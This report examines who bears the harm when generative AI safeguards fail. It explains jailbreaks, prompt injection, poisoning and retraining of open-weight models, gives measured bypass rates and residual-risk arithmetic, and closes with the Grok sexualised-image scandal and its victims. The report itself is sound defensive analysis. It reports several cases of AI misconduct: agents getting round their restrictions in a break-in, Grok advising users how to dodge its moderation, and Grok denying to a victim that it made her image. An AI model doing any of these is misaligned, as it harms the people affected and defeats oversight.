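# Who bears the harm when generative AI safeguards are defeated

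## How safeguards are defeated and who is involved

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or software code on request. The companies that build and sell them add safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a model from producing harmful output or acting against its user. Safeguards stop a great deal of misuse, but not all of it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that no AI system on the market has "perfectly robust defenses". When a safeguard fails, the harm may fall on the user, the business that offered the system, or someone who has never used it. A contract, an insurance policy or a court can shift the loss to someone else, and much of the dispute over AI liability is about when they should.

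### From training data to product

Some of that dispute is about how models are built. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, describes the stages. Developers first gather an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet. In pre-training, the program processes these examples and adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts influence one another, until it has learned the patterns. A model that has processed enough romantic poetry can then write more of it. Because this ability doesn't come from written rules, developers can't remove dangerous knowledge by deleting a rule. Instead, they add a further stage, post-training, in which they use new examples and human ratings to push the model towards useful answers and away from harmful ones.

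Few people use a model on its own. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters, web access and links to other software. Other companies can rent a model and build on it, so a shop's customer service chatbot may run on a model the shop did not train and cannot inspect.

An agent is a model that can act as well as answer, because someone has connected it to tools, accounts or a means of payment. The US standards agency NIST gives a similar definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) and adds that businesses can run agents with little or no human oversight. An agent that reads email and books flights is more useful than a chatbot that gives advice about flights, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it.

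### Where the safeguards sit

The innermost safeguard is in the model itself. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. In post-training, they reward the model for declining harmful requests and train it on known attacks so it learns to resist them. This training gives the model a strong tendency to refuse but does not guarantee that it will.

Filters, which engineers call classifiers, sit around the model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary on one of Anthropic's models, quotes the company's description of them as "separate AI systems that detect potential misuse" and keep the main model from responding. On Fable 5, a request that sets off the cybersecurity or biology filter goes to a different model, and the user gets a notice. When a filter flags a suspected attempt to get spam or malware, Anthropic can take the milder step of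 adding instructions to the conversation that steer the answer.

The next layer is the application, the product someone has built around the model. Its builder decides which documents the model reads, which tools it can use, and whether a person must approve a payment before it goes through. These limits can work very well, but they can also make the product less useful. For example, an agent shut off from the outside world can't do much harm, but it can't book a flight either. Human approval is also imperfect, because people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

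The last layer is account monitoring, which looks for patterns across many conversations, often after the fact, and can lead to a ban. The other layers are bad at spotting such patterns. Bengio and colleagues point out that a user can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and ask for each in a separate conversation, and a filter that checks one message at a time may miss the harm. OpenAI describes its protection against cyber abuse as a stack of this kind, with trained refusals, then classifiers, then offline detection. This layered approach is usually called defence in depth, and Anthropic justifies it by saying that no single mechanism is perfect.

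Different companies control different layers of safeguards. Only the developer can change how a closed model is trained to refuse requests. Either the developer or the business using the model may run filters, and the business decides what its agent can access. After an incident, knowing which layer failed narrows down who could have acted to prevent it.

### Four ways past them

NIST's catalogue *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks partly by what the attacker controls, which may be the questions put to the model, the documents it reads, the data it learned from, or the model itself.

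In a jailbreak, a user gets past a model's safeguards using only prompts. For example, a man might ask a chatbot to write a text message that looks as if it came from his neighbour's bank. The chatbot might refuse at first, then write the message when he pretends it is a prop for a play. Vassilev and colleagues give two reasons why such tricks work. Sometimes the model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse, and the attacker finds a request that the model follows instead of refusing. In other cases, the request comes in a form that the model understands but that its safety training never covered.

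In a prompt injection the attacker never talks to the model at all. He hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page or an email, and they turn it against its own user. A woman asks her email assistant to summarise the morning's messages. One of them contains a line, invisible to her, telling the assistant to forward her bank statements to a stranger, and it does. The weakness is structural: a language model receives its orders and its reading matter through the same channel, and has no sure way to tell them apart. (The full name is indirect prompt injection. Security researchers also speak of direct prompt injection, where the user types the hostile instructions, but that overlaps so heavily with jailbreaking that it is easier to think of it that way.)

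Poisoning happens earlier, sometimes long before anyone is harmed. The attacker adds material to a model's training data to plant a behaviour that surfaces later. Developers collect data from so much of the internet that an outsider can publish pages they are likely to include, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, the attacker may need to poison only a relatively small portion of the data. For example, a coding assistant trained on doctored examples might suggest insecure code to a small firm building its first web shop. An attacker can also offer a poisoned model for others to build on, and researchers have found that the planted behaviour can survive further safety training.

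The fourth way is to retrain a model whose developer has published its weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machine and train it further, including on examples that teach it not to refuse. For example, a man could download an image generator trained not to produce nudity, retrain it, and make fake nude pictures of a colleague. The developer's filters and account monitoring can't stop him, because the only safeguard included in the download is the one trained into the model. Bengio and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible, because copies remain elsewhere even after a hosting site takes a model down, although removal does deter casual users. Some developers of closed models also sell retraining as a service, which attackers can use too, but those models still run on the developer's machines.

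### The people in the story

The developer trains the model and builds safeguards into it. The deployer puts the model into a product or service and offers it to others. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A platform hosts what other people make. It may be a social network where a fake picture spreads or a site where people download models. The user is whoever gives the system its tasks. A third party is someone harmed by a model's output or action who neither used the system nor agreed to its terms.

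Developers and deployers see different risks. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the agency's guidance on managing AI risk that is now under revision, notes that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, while deployers may not realise that their use creates dangers the developer never considered. Each can therefore believe in good faith that the other is managing the risks.

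Who attacks whom also changes from case to case.

| Case | Attacker | Who loses first | Usual method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user attacks a third party | The person at the keyboard | Someone who never used the system | Jailbreak, or a retrained open-weight model |
| An outsider attacks the user | Whoever wrote the web page or email | The person whose assistant it is | Prompt injection, sometimes poisoning |
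| An outsider attacks the deployer | A stranger writing to a company's chatbot or agent | The business, and perhaps its customers | Jailbreak or prompt injection |

When a user attacks a third party, the user has accepted the terms of service but the victim has not, and may not even know which model was involved. When the user is the target, the victim is the one who has a contract with the provider, as the woman with the email assistant does. She did nothing wrong, but the log shows her own assistant sending the statements from her own account.

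A stranger who attacks a deployer, such as a shop, through its chatbot is technically a user, but he counts as an outsider because the shop is his target. He may want the chatbot's hidden instructions, which some businesses regard as trade secrets, or to misuse the tools connected to it. If those tools can access customer records, the attack can also harm the shop's customers.

### Defeated, missing and misbehaving

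All of these cases are adversarial failures, in which somebody deliberately crafted an input, a document or a modification to defeat a safeguard. Two other kinds of incident produce similar headlines and are easy to confuse with them.

One case is a product released with hardly any safeguards. When xAI's chatbot Grok undressed real people in images at users' request, in a scandal at the turn of 2026, the users had little or nothing to defeat. The other case is a model that misbehaves with no attacker present. NIST lists this as a separate risk from attacks and planted backdoors, since an uncompromised model may still pursue the wrong objective, or satisfy the letter of a task in a way that nobody wanted. The July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing site Hugging Face roughly fits here, because OpenAI's own experimental agents got round the restrictions on them, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* recounts.

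The distinction matters because everyone else can blame an attacker if there is one. In Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023), the legal scholar and computer scientist Peter Henderson imagines a terrorist group that uses a model to recruit. The model's creator could argue that the group bypassed the safeguards, through elaborate prompting or retraining, and so broke the causal link between the creator's conduct and the harm. Henderson assumed models that do not take autonomous actions, so the essay is a poor guide to how a court would treat a hijacked agent. The same kind of argument still applies to agents, but it requires both a safeguard and someone who defeated it. A company can't use it if it shipped almost no protection, or if its model went wrong without an attacker, because then the only people left to blame are those who built, tested, deployed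 or supervised the model.

It is not always clear what counts as defeating a safeguard, however. Bengio and colleagues report that users can sometimes get harmful output just by rephrasing a request. If a filter fails that easily, it would be strange for its owner to avoid responsibility by calling the user an attacker. The skill and effort an attack took seem a better test of responsibility than whether a safeguard existed.

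It can also be hard to prove that an attack took place. From the outside, a poisoned model looks much like one that misbehaves without any tampering, and an agent that followed a hidden instruction in an email looks like one that made a mistake. An investigator would need conversation logs or training records to tell the difference, and the companies are far more likely to have these than the person who was harmed.

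### The risk that is left

Suppose that every company involved has done sensible things at every layer. Some harm will still get through, and the name for it is residual risk: the expected harm that remains after the chosen safeguards are in place. "Expected" has its ordinary statistical meaning, so in the simplest case

residual risk = number of attempts × share that succeed × average loss per success.

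As a hypothetical example, if people try to misuse a service 10,000 times a year, the safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and each success costs somebody $500 on average, the residual risk is 10,000 × 0.01 × $500, or $50,000 a year. A further filter that halved the successes would reduce this to $25,000, but somebody would have to pay for the filter, and it might block lawful users more often. The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed, since a hundred small frauds and one ruined life can add up to the same sum.

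NIST accepts that some risk will always remain, and warns that trying to eliminate it entirely can be counterproductive. It says this residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". Yet under the same guidance, each organisation decides, within the law, how much risk it will tolerate. A developer or deployer therefore chooses how much risk to leave in the product, and much of that risk falls on other people. NIST says providers should document the residual risk, which would help inform users, but this doesn't help people who would never read the documentation, such as a colleague shown in fake pictures.

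The people or companies that could have prevented such a loss may not be the ones who suffer it or the ones who pay for it in the end. With the forwarded bank statements, the developer could have trained the model to resist hidden instructions better, and the deployer could have made the assistant ask before sending anything to a new address. The woman whose statements were forwarded suffers the loss. Whether she can recover anything from either company, or from the stranger if anyone ever finds him, depends on rules that mostly predate assistants like hers.

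## Why risk remains after every defence, and how large it is

Developers acknowledge that some attacks will get through. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Anthropic had a reason to stress the point, because a reported jailbreak had just led the government to force its Fable 5 model offline. But its rival OpenAI similarly describes jailbreaks as "an endemic issue for AI models" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September.

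### Jailbreaks now take hours

Anthropic and OpenAI worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. A narrow jailbreak works only in specific circumstances. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks. It also says someone will probably find universal ones, although testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding any. OpenAI thinks universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model built on deep learning, the technique behind all of today's chatbots.

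If nobody can rule out jailbreaks, the next best thing is to make them harder to produce. Anthropic tries to ensure that any jailbreak is either narrow or takes a lot of resources to produce, and it relies on monitoring to catch the people who use them. It keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose. For GPT-5.6, an earlier model, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks and fix them before attackers found them.

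The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the effort needed to defeat safeguards in hours of its own experts' time. In December 2025, it reported that it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the UK government announced that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, or about 40-fold. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, said in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours in six months.

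In spring 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step agent tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

A safeguard that takes a specialist six hours to defeat will put off a bored teenager. For a criminal group, six hours is little work, and only one person has to do it if he then shares the method. The protection is also uneven. Davies reported that testers working on a single model needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes to get other harmful content. It makes sense to guard most carefully against a weapon that could kill thousands of people, but this means that the best figures describe the safeguards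 against rare catastrophes and are a poor guide to how well the same model is protected against more ordinary abuse.

Newer models resist jailbreaks better. Shortly before Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests on the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. The comparison slightly favours Astra because OpenAI generated the attacks specifically to beat earlier models, but the test also left out the filters that surround the model in the product. Four outside firms then attacked the model and its safeguards together, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks on software, and the company added protections against them. Researchers outside the companies regularly break published defences by designing new attacks around them.

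### Prompt injection may have no complete fix

The outlook for prompt injection is worse, because the weakness comes from how language models work. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, explains this by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on websites. Its author, David C, is a technical director at the centre.

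In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form, and the site's database runs them. Engineers solved this by sending the site's commands and the visitor's text separately, so the database can never treat the text as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

Developers can train a model to prioritise its owner's instructions, or mark outside text as material to read rather than instructions to follow. Both defences make prompt injection harder, but the underlying technology doesn't distinguish between instructions and other text. David C thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent the attack, and he tells security teams to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove.

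David C advises limiting what a hijacked model can do. A business should work out the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools, and build in limits that don't depend on the model's judgement. For example, a model reading a stranger's text should have only the stranger's permissions. An email assistant built this way could still summarise a stranger's message, but it couldn't obey a hidden instruction to forward bank statements. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. Most of these decisions belong to the deployer, which can make them without knowing how to fix the model.

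Training can greatly reduce the success rate of prompt injections, but it may not be enough, because attackers can try more than once. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of prompt injections, up from 96.23% for the previous model, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of working, an attacker would have about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts, and about a 50% chance in 330.

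The security firm Gray Swan tested Astra on 1,810 prompt injections. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed, compared with 27% for Astra's predecessor. Gray Swan selected these attacks, as real attackers do, so the 8.5% estimate is more useful for judging what a persistent attacker can expect. It does not measure how often an ordinary user's assistant gets hijacked.

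An attacker can also succeed by trying many victims once each instead of one victim repeatedly. If he emails the same hidden instruction to 100,000 people whose assistants each have a 0.21% chance of following it, he can expect 210 of the assistants to do so.

### When a bypass does no harm

All of these figures count the times an attacker got past a safeguard. When a jailbreak succeeds, usually nobody has been harmed yet. Harm follows only if the model's answer is correct and detailed enough to use, the attacker acts on it, and the attack works on somebody. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI says it is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

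*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) measured part of the gap. Five copies of a small language model wrote jailbreaks, kept the ones that worked best and recombined them over 15 rounds. Each round covered three tasks: giving instructions for explosives, writing a template for a phishing email (a message that tricks people into giving up passwords or money), and breaking into a computer system. This produced 225 attempts against each of two models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. A rival company's model graded the answers, and one of the researchers read every answer it scored as a success.

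| Result | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 225 | 225 |
| Successes according to the automated judge | 137 (60.9%) | 90 (40.0%) |
| Answers with usable harmful content, on manual review | 103 (45.8%) | 0 |

The judge had given some of Claude's answers credit for following the requested format, even though their content was a refusal. Other apparent successes were harmless reinterpretations of the request, or general educational material with warnings attached. But three quarters of GPT-4o's apparent successes were real. There is therefore no standard discount for turning a reported jailbreak rate into a rate of useful help for criminals, because the share of false successes could range from a minority to nearly all.

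The zero should be treated with caution because one person judged each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions, so nobody can check them. When Riegler and colleagues ran two other automated graders over all the answers, using a published scoring guide, they rated 4.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful, partly because the guide gives credit for partial help. The same graders rated 42.7% and 44.0% of GPT-4o's answers as harmful, so the large difference between the models remains. Both models are now out of date, so the percentages shouldn't be used to estimate the risk from current ones.

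The study measured how often the attacker got usable help, which comes before any harm. Even GPT-4o's 103 harmful answers had no victims. A phishing template hurts nobody until someone sends the message and someone else believes it.

The step from a successful attack to harm is much shorter for an agent than for a chatbot. When a prompt injection makes an assistant forward someone's bank statements, the harm happens as soon as the attack works, without the attacker having to understand an answer or carry out a plan. A low rate of harm from jailbroken chatbots is therefore weak evidence that hijacked agents are safe.

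### How serious is a jailbreak?

Once Fable 5 was available again, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with industry partners. The scale covers only cybersecurity and is meant to give companies and governments a common way to describe how dangerous a particular jailbreak is.

The scale has four axes. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond their existing tools. Output that matches a human expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work gets the top score. Breadth is how many kinds of target or task the technique works on. Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A method that is already public gets the top score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find can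 score zero.

The scores add up to a provisional level from 0 (informational) through low, medium and high to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise this level, for example if the jailbreak would take a long time to fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. If a jailbreak had led a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, it would have ranked as more severe because it gave attackers something new and dangerous. If the same jailbreak produced the same behaviour today, it would score 0, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so attackers would gain nothing.

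A scale that measures capability gain, meaning what an attacker can do with the model that he couldn't do without it, is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first. It is less useful for working out who has been hurt, because it doesn't count attempts or victims. If a criminal uses a jailbreak to get malware he could have found elsewhere and wipes a small firm's files with it, the capability gain is zero, but the firm has still lost its files. The scale does matter for judging whether the developer made things worse.

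Anthropic also has a stake in where the baseline is set. It had said that the jailbreak behind the Fable 5 suspension exposed only simple flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. If that is right, the jailbreak would apparently score 0 on Anthropic's own scale. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to do the scoring, though it doesn't make the scale wrong. OpenAI said in September that it too was working with industry partners on a common rating system. Riegler and colleagues consider it an open question whether Anthropic's draft will become a shared standard.

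### From failure rates to victims

Since a bypass and a harm are different events, the simple formula for residual risk needs a separate term for each:

residual harm = attempts × share that get through × share that lead to real harm × loss per case.

A safeguard that stops 99% of attacks may well be the best available, but it can still leave new victims every day. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people make 10,000 hostile attempts a day on a service and its safeguards miss 1% of them, or 100 attempts. If 5% of those lead to real harm, there are 5 new victims a day, or 1,825 a year. At an average loss of $2,000 each, the losses come to $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

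A large service could plausibly receive this many attempts. Anthropic says it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. A service with 100 million daily users would need only one hostile attempt per 10,000 users to reach that number. Small changes in the other numbers also matter a great deal.

| Invented case | Attempts a day | Share missed | Share of those leading to harm | Cases a day |
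|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| Safeguards miss a tenth as many | 10,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.5 |
| Same better safeguards, twenty times the attempts | 200,000 | 0.1% | 5% | 10 |
| Original safeguards, on an agent that can act | 10,000 | 1% | 50% | 50 |

In the third case, the developer has made its safeguards ten times better, but the number of victims has doubled. A company can truthfully report that each new model is safer than the last while the total harm grows, because more people use it and more of them attack it. The fourth case shows what can happen when a chatbot becomes an agent. Better safeguards might reduce the share of attacks they miss, but the remaining failures are so much more likely to do damage that the total harm still rises.

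Averages from ordinary users are the wrong inputs for the formula. The attackers who get through are likely to be more skilled and determined, and they are probably also better at turning a bypass into a crime. If so, the share of bypasses that lead to harm could be well above the share in a sample of casual jailbreakers.

Rare disasters make the loss per case even harder to estimate. One scenario that OpenAI uses to plan its safeguards is an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a service has a one in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion loss. The expected cost is $10 million a year, nearly three times the cost of all 1,825 ordinary cases in the first example. Yet the service could run for decades without such an event, so an average loss calculated from its past incidents would leave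 out most of the risk.

Real figures are scarce for every part of the formula. A developer can count the attacks it detects, but it needs to know about the ones it missed. Tests help, though their attacks are often much harder than normal traffic. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remains limited. Better data would have to come partly from victims, and someone who loses her savings to a phishing email usually cannot tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

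## People harmed who never used the system

The women whose photographs Grok altered at the turn of 2026 could easily find out which model was involved, unlike most victims of phishing, because the chatbot posted the results publicly under its own name. The episode is unusually well documented for the same reason. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, developed Grok and also owned the social network X. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence in October, according to Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026).

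### How a request reached a stranger

X users can tag Grok's account in a reply to request a picture, which Grok posts publicly in the same thread. At first, only paying users could have it edit images this way. xAI opened the feature to everyone on X on 24 December 2025, according to the class action complaint in *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (Berger Montague, 2026).

Anyone could reply to a stranger's holiday photo and ask Grok to put her in a bikini. She didn't have to agree, and she might not notice. Researchers at AI Forensics found teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves and asked Grok for harmless edits, such as making them look like a ballerina. Men then replied and asked Grok to strip the teenagers down to bikinis.

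The surge came after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine, about fourteen times as many. Musk's first public response, on 2 January, was a laughing emoji, according to the timeline in *Live Coverage* (Dupré, 2026). The next day he warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face consequences.

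On 8 January X limited image generation to paying subscribers. The plaintiffs in the class action say this merely put a price on the abuse, and they cite researchers who still counted 1,500 such images an hour the next day. But the paywall seems to have reduced the volume. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that the researcher Genevieve Oh had counted about 6,700 an hour a few days earlier.

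On 14 January, X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app and website continued to produce nude images of real people, according to Dupré. Reuters found in February that Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users warned that the subjects hadn't consented.

### How many images?

Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find the images containing women among 525,000 that Grok posted in the first week of January, and another to identify which of those were sexual. The reporters checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

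The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. It classed 65% of the sample as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million images in the full set. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

The gap between 41% and 65% is too large to be due to chance, because a random sample of 20,000 has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The definitions explain more of it. The center counted men and children as well as women, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, which would include Musk's own bikini picture. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) notes that the center also didn't say how many of the images lacked consent. Some of the people shown may have requested the pictures themselves, so three million is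 probably too high a count of images that wronged somebody.

The figure for children is based on 101 pictures, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age.

AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire. It also found that 2% showed someone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

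| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million | About 8,300 |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Anyone in a sexual pose, underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual | About 3 million | About 11,400 |
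| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | About 161,000 | About 6,700 |
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample | No estimate |

All four looked only at what Grok's account posted publicly on X, so they missed whatever people made privately on the app and website. None counted victims, and one woman might appear in a single picture or in hundreds.

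### Did users defeat the safeguards?

On 23 November 2026, the day Virginia and Oregon sued it, SpaceX said that people who tried to make child sex abuse images with Grok had knowingly broken its terms and were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It said that classifiers screen every prompt and check every image, that it promptly tightened its protections when some people got around them, and that it reports offenders to the police. Silverman (2026) quotes the statement at length in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*.

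xAI's policies banned the sexual exploitation of children, and its published safety instructions told Grok not to create child sexual abuse material, even fictional. Musk wrote on 14 January that Grok's adult setting was supposed to allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", in a post reproduced in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026). He also said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made ("Literally zero"), according to CyberScoop's *Undressed victims file class action lawsuit against xAI for Grok deepfakes*. xAI is suing at least two people whom it accuses of using Grok to make abuse images of children.

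The plaintiffs and the two states say that the protections were mostly missing. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filtering of prompts and images, and effective monitoring of how users got around its restrictions. The class action quotes Grok's published instructions, which gave it "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless told otherwise. The plaintiffs conclude that xAI programmed Grok to make any adult sexual image a user wanted. The quotation alone doesn't establish that, since a filter outside the model could still have blocked the image, but the plaintiffs also say that xAI didn't properly filter prompts on X.

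When Reuters sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, all three declined to produce any images. Grok's output changed once the company acted. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* (2026) found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. The paywall may have caused part of that drop by driving casual users away, but the researchers took the drop as a sign of new safeguards. If they were right, the company could have had those safeguards in place on 24 December.

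Virginia's investigators found evidence that helps both sides. Grok had moderation to get around, at least by the time they tested it. But they found that the moderation was inconsistent, and that if users asked how to get around it, the chatbot could advise them to avoid the words that triggered it.

The two accounts may be describing different pictures. The company's statement is about sexual content involving minors and explicit images of real people, and some of the people who made those may well have worked to get around the safeguards. But most of the scandal's millions of images seem to have been of women in bikinis or underwear. Users could get these by typing "put her in a bikini", without circumventing anything, and X didn't announce a block on such edits until 14 January. Much of the harm therefore can't be blamed on attackers.

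xAI had also been warned. On 15 August 2025, less than two weeks after it launched its image and video tool Grok Imagine with a "spicy" mode, fifteen groups called on officials to investigate the tool. Consumer Federation of America's *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (2026) repeated the request on 5 January, after the tool had been built into a social network.

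### What the victims had to do

The lead plaintiff in the class action over Grok posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on 2 January. The next day she found that Grok had altered it to show her in a revealing bikini. According to her complaint, as described in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy* (Hendrix, 2026), X refused to take the picture down. She then complained to Grok, which replied that it hadn't made the image and couldn't make or edit images. The picture stayed up for three days with no label marking it as AI-generated. More than a hundred people saw it, and she worried that her employer or colleagues would think she had taken it herself.

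A woman in India whom BOOM's *Put her in a bikini* calls Nisha also reported her picture to X. A day later she heard that it broke no rules. She closed her account, then opened another under a different name so that she could ask the man who had requested the picture to remove it. He ignored her. Finally she wrote to him posing as her husband and threatened to go to the police, thinking he might take a man more seriously.

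Even when Ashley St. Clair, a well-known commentator who has a child with Musk, reported several images, X removed only some and ruled that others were within its guidelines, according to the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *Grok Still Allows Undressing of Women, Despite New Geo-based Restrictions*. Grok had made one of the images from a photo of her at 14.

All three women knew that the pictures existed. Another woman, now in her twenties, joined a different class action as Jane Doe 4. She alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from one photograph of her at about 11, and that he traded such images online. She had never seen the pictures, so she could hardly have reported them. According to her complaint, as described in Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026), the company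 behind Grok sent the authorities a single tip about her, which included none of the images, and didn't supply the stepfather's internet address even after officials had asked several times. The company didn't respond to questions about the case.

Each of these women found the picture, reported it, waited and argued, and some hired a lawyer. None of this would have been necessary if the system had refused to make the picture. Their work does not undo the harm, because anyone who saw a picture could have saved a copy.

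### Hotlines and investigators

Some of that work passes to people whose job is to deal with abuse images. In the United States, online companies must report suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearing house that passes reports to the police. Oregon says that xAI sent the center more than 135,000 reports from 2025 onwards, and that investigators could initially act on fewer than 13,500 of them because the rest lacked necessary information. By that count, at least nine in ten reports took work to process but didn't give the police enough to start on. Other companies are also at fault. The center wrote in March that many leave out such details because the law doesn't require them.

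Reports from xAI and X together rose from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026. Oregon treats the rise as evidence that Grok's safeguards failed. It may be, but X also reports ordinary photographs and videos that people upload, and a company under scrutiny may search harder for material to report.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) does much of the UK's work of reviewing suspected child abuse images and getting illegal ones taken down. According to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026), its analysts confirmed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. Because the 2026 figure covers only six months, the monthly rate nearly tripled. Where analysts recorded age and sex, 98% of the images showed girls.

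These are still images only. The IWF also assessed 3,443 AI-generated videos in 2025 and put 65% of them in the most severe category under UK law, compared with 43% of other videos (Jacques, 2026, *IWF reports sharp rise in AI-generated child sexual abuse material online*). Analysts have to watch the videos to classify them, so they bear part of the harm too.

Children can also contact the IWF themselves through Report Remove, which it runs with the helpline Childline. If an image is illegal, analysts work to remove it from the internet and can also block it before anyone posts it. In the first half of 2026, children believed that at least some of the images were fake in 420 reports, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). Analysts confirmed illegal images in 268 of the 2026 reports. The service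 began asking children about fakes only in 2025, so some of the rise could come from more children knowing they can say an image is fake.

The IWF's count of 6,310 illegal images found across the internet in six months isn't directly comparable with the estimate that Grok alone made 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days. An IWF analyst looked at each of the 6,310 and decided that it met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. The 23,000 is an extrapolation, and it includes pictures of children in swimwear, many of which might not meet that definition. The IWF's figures also don't show which model made an image, or whether anyone had to defeat a safeguard to get it.

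### Organisations attacked with someone else's model

A misused model can also harm companies and public bodies that had no part in its use. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to break into about thirty organisations. They included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a small number of the targets.

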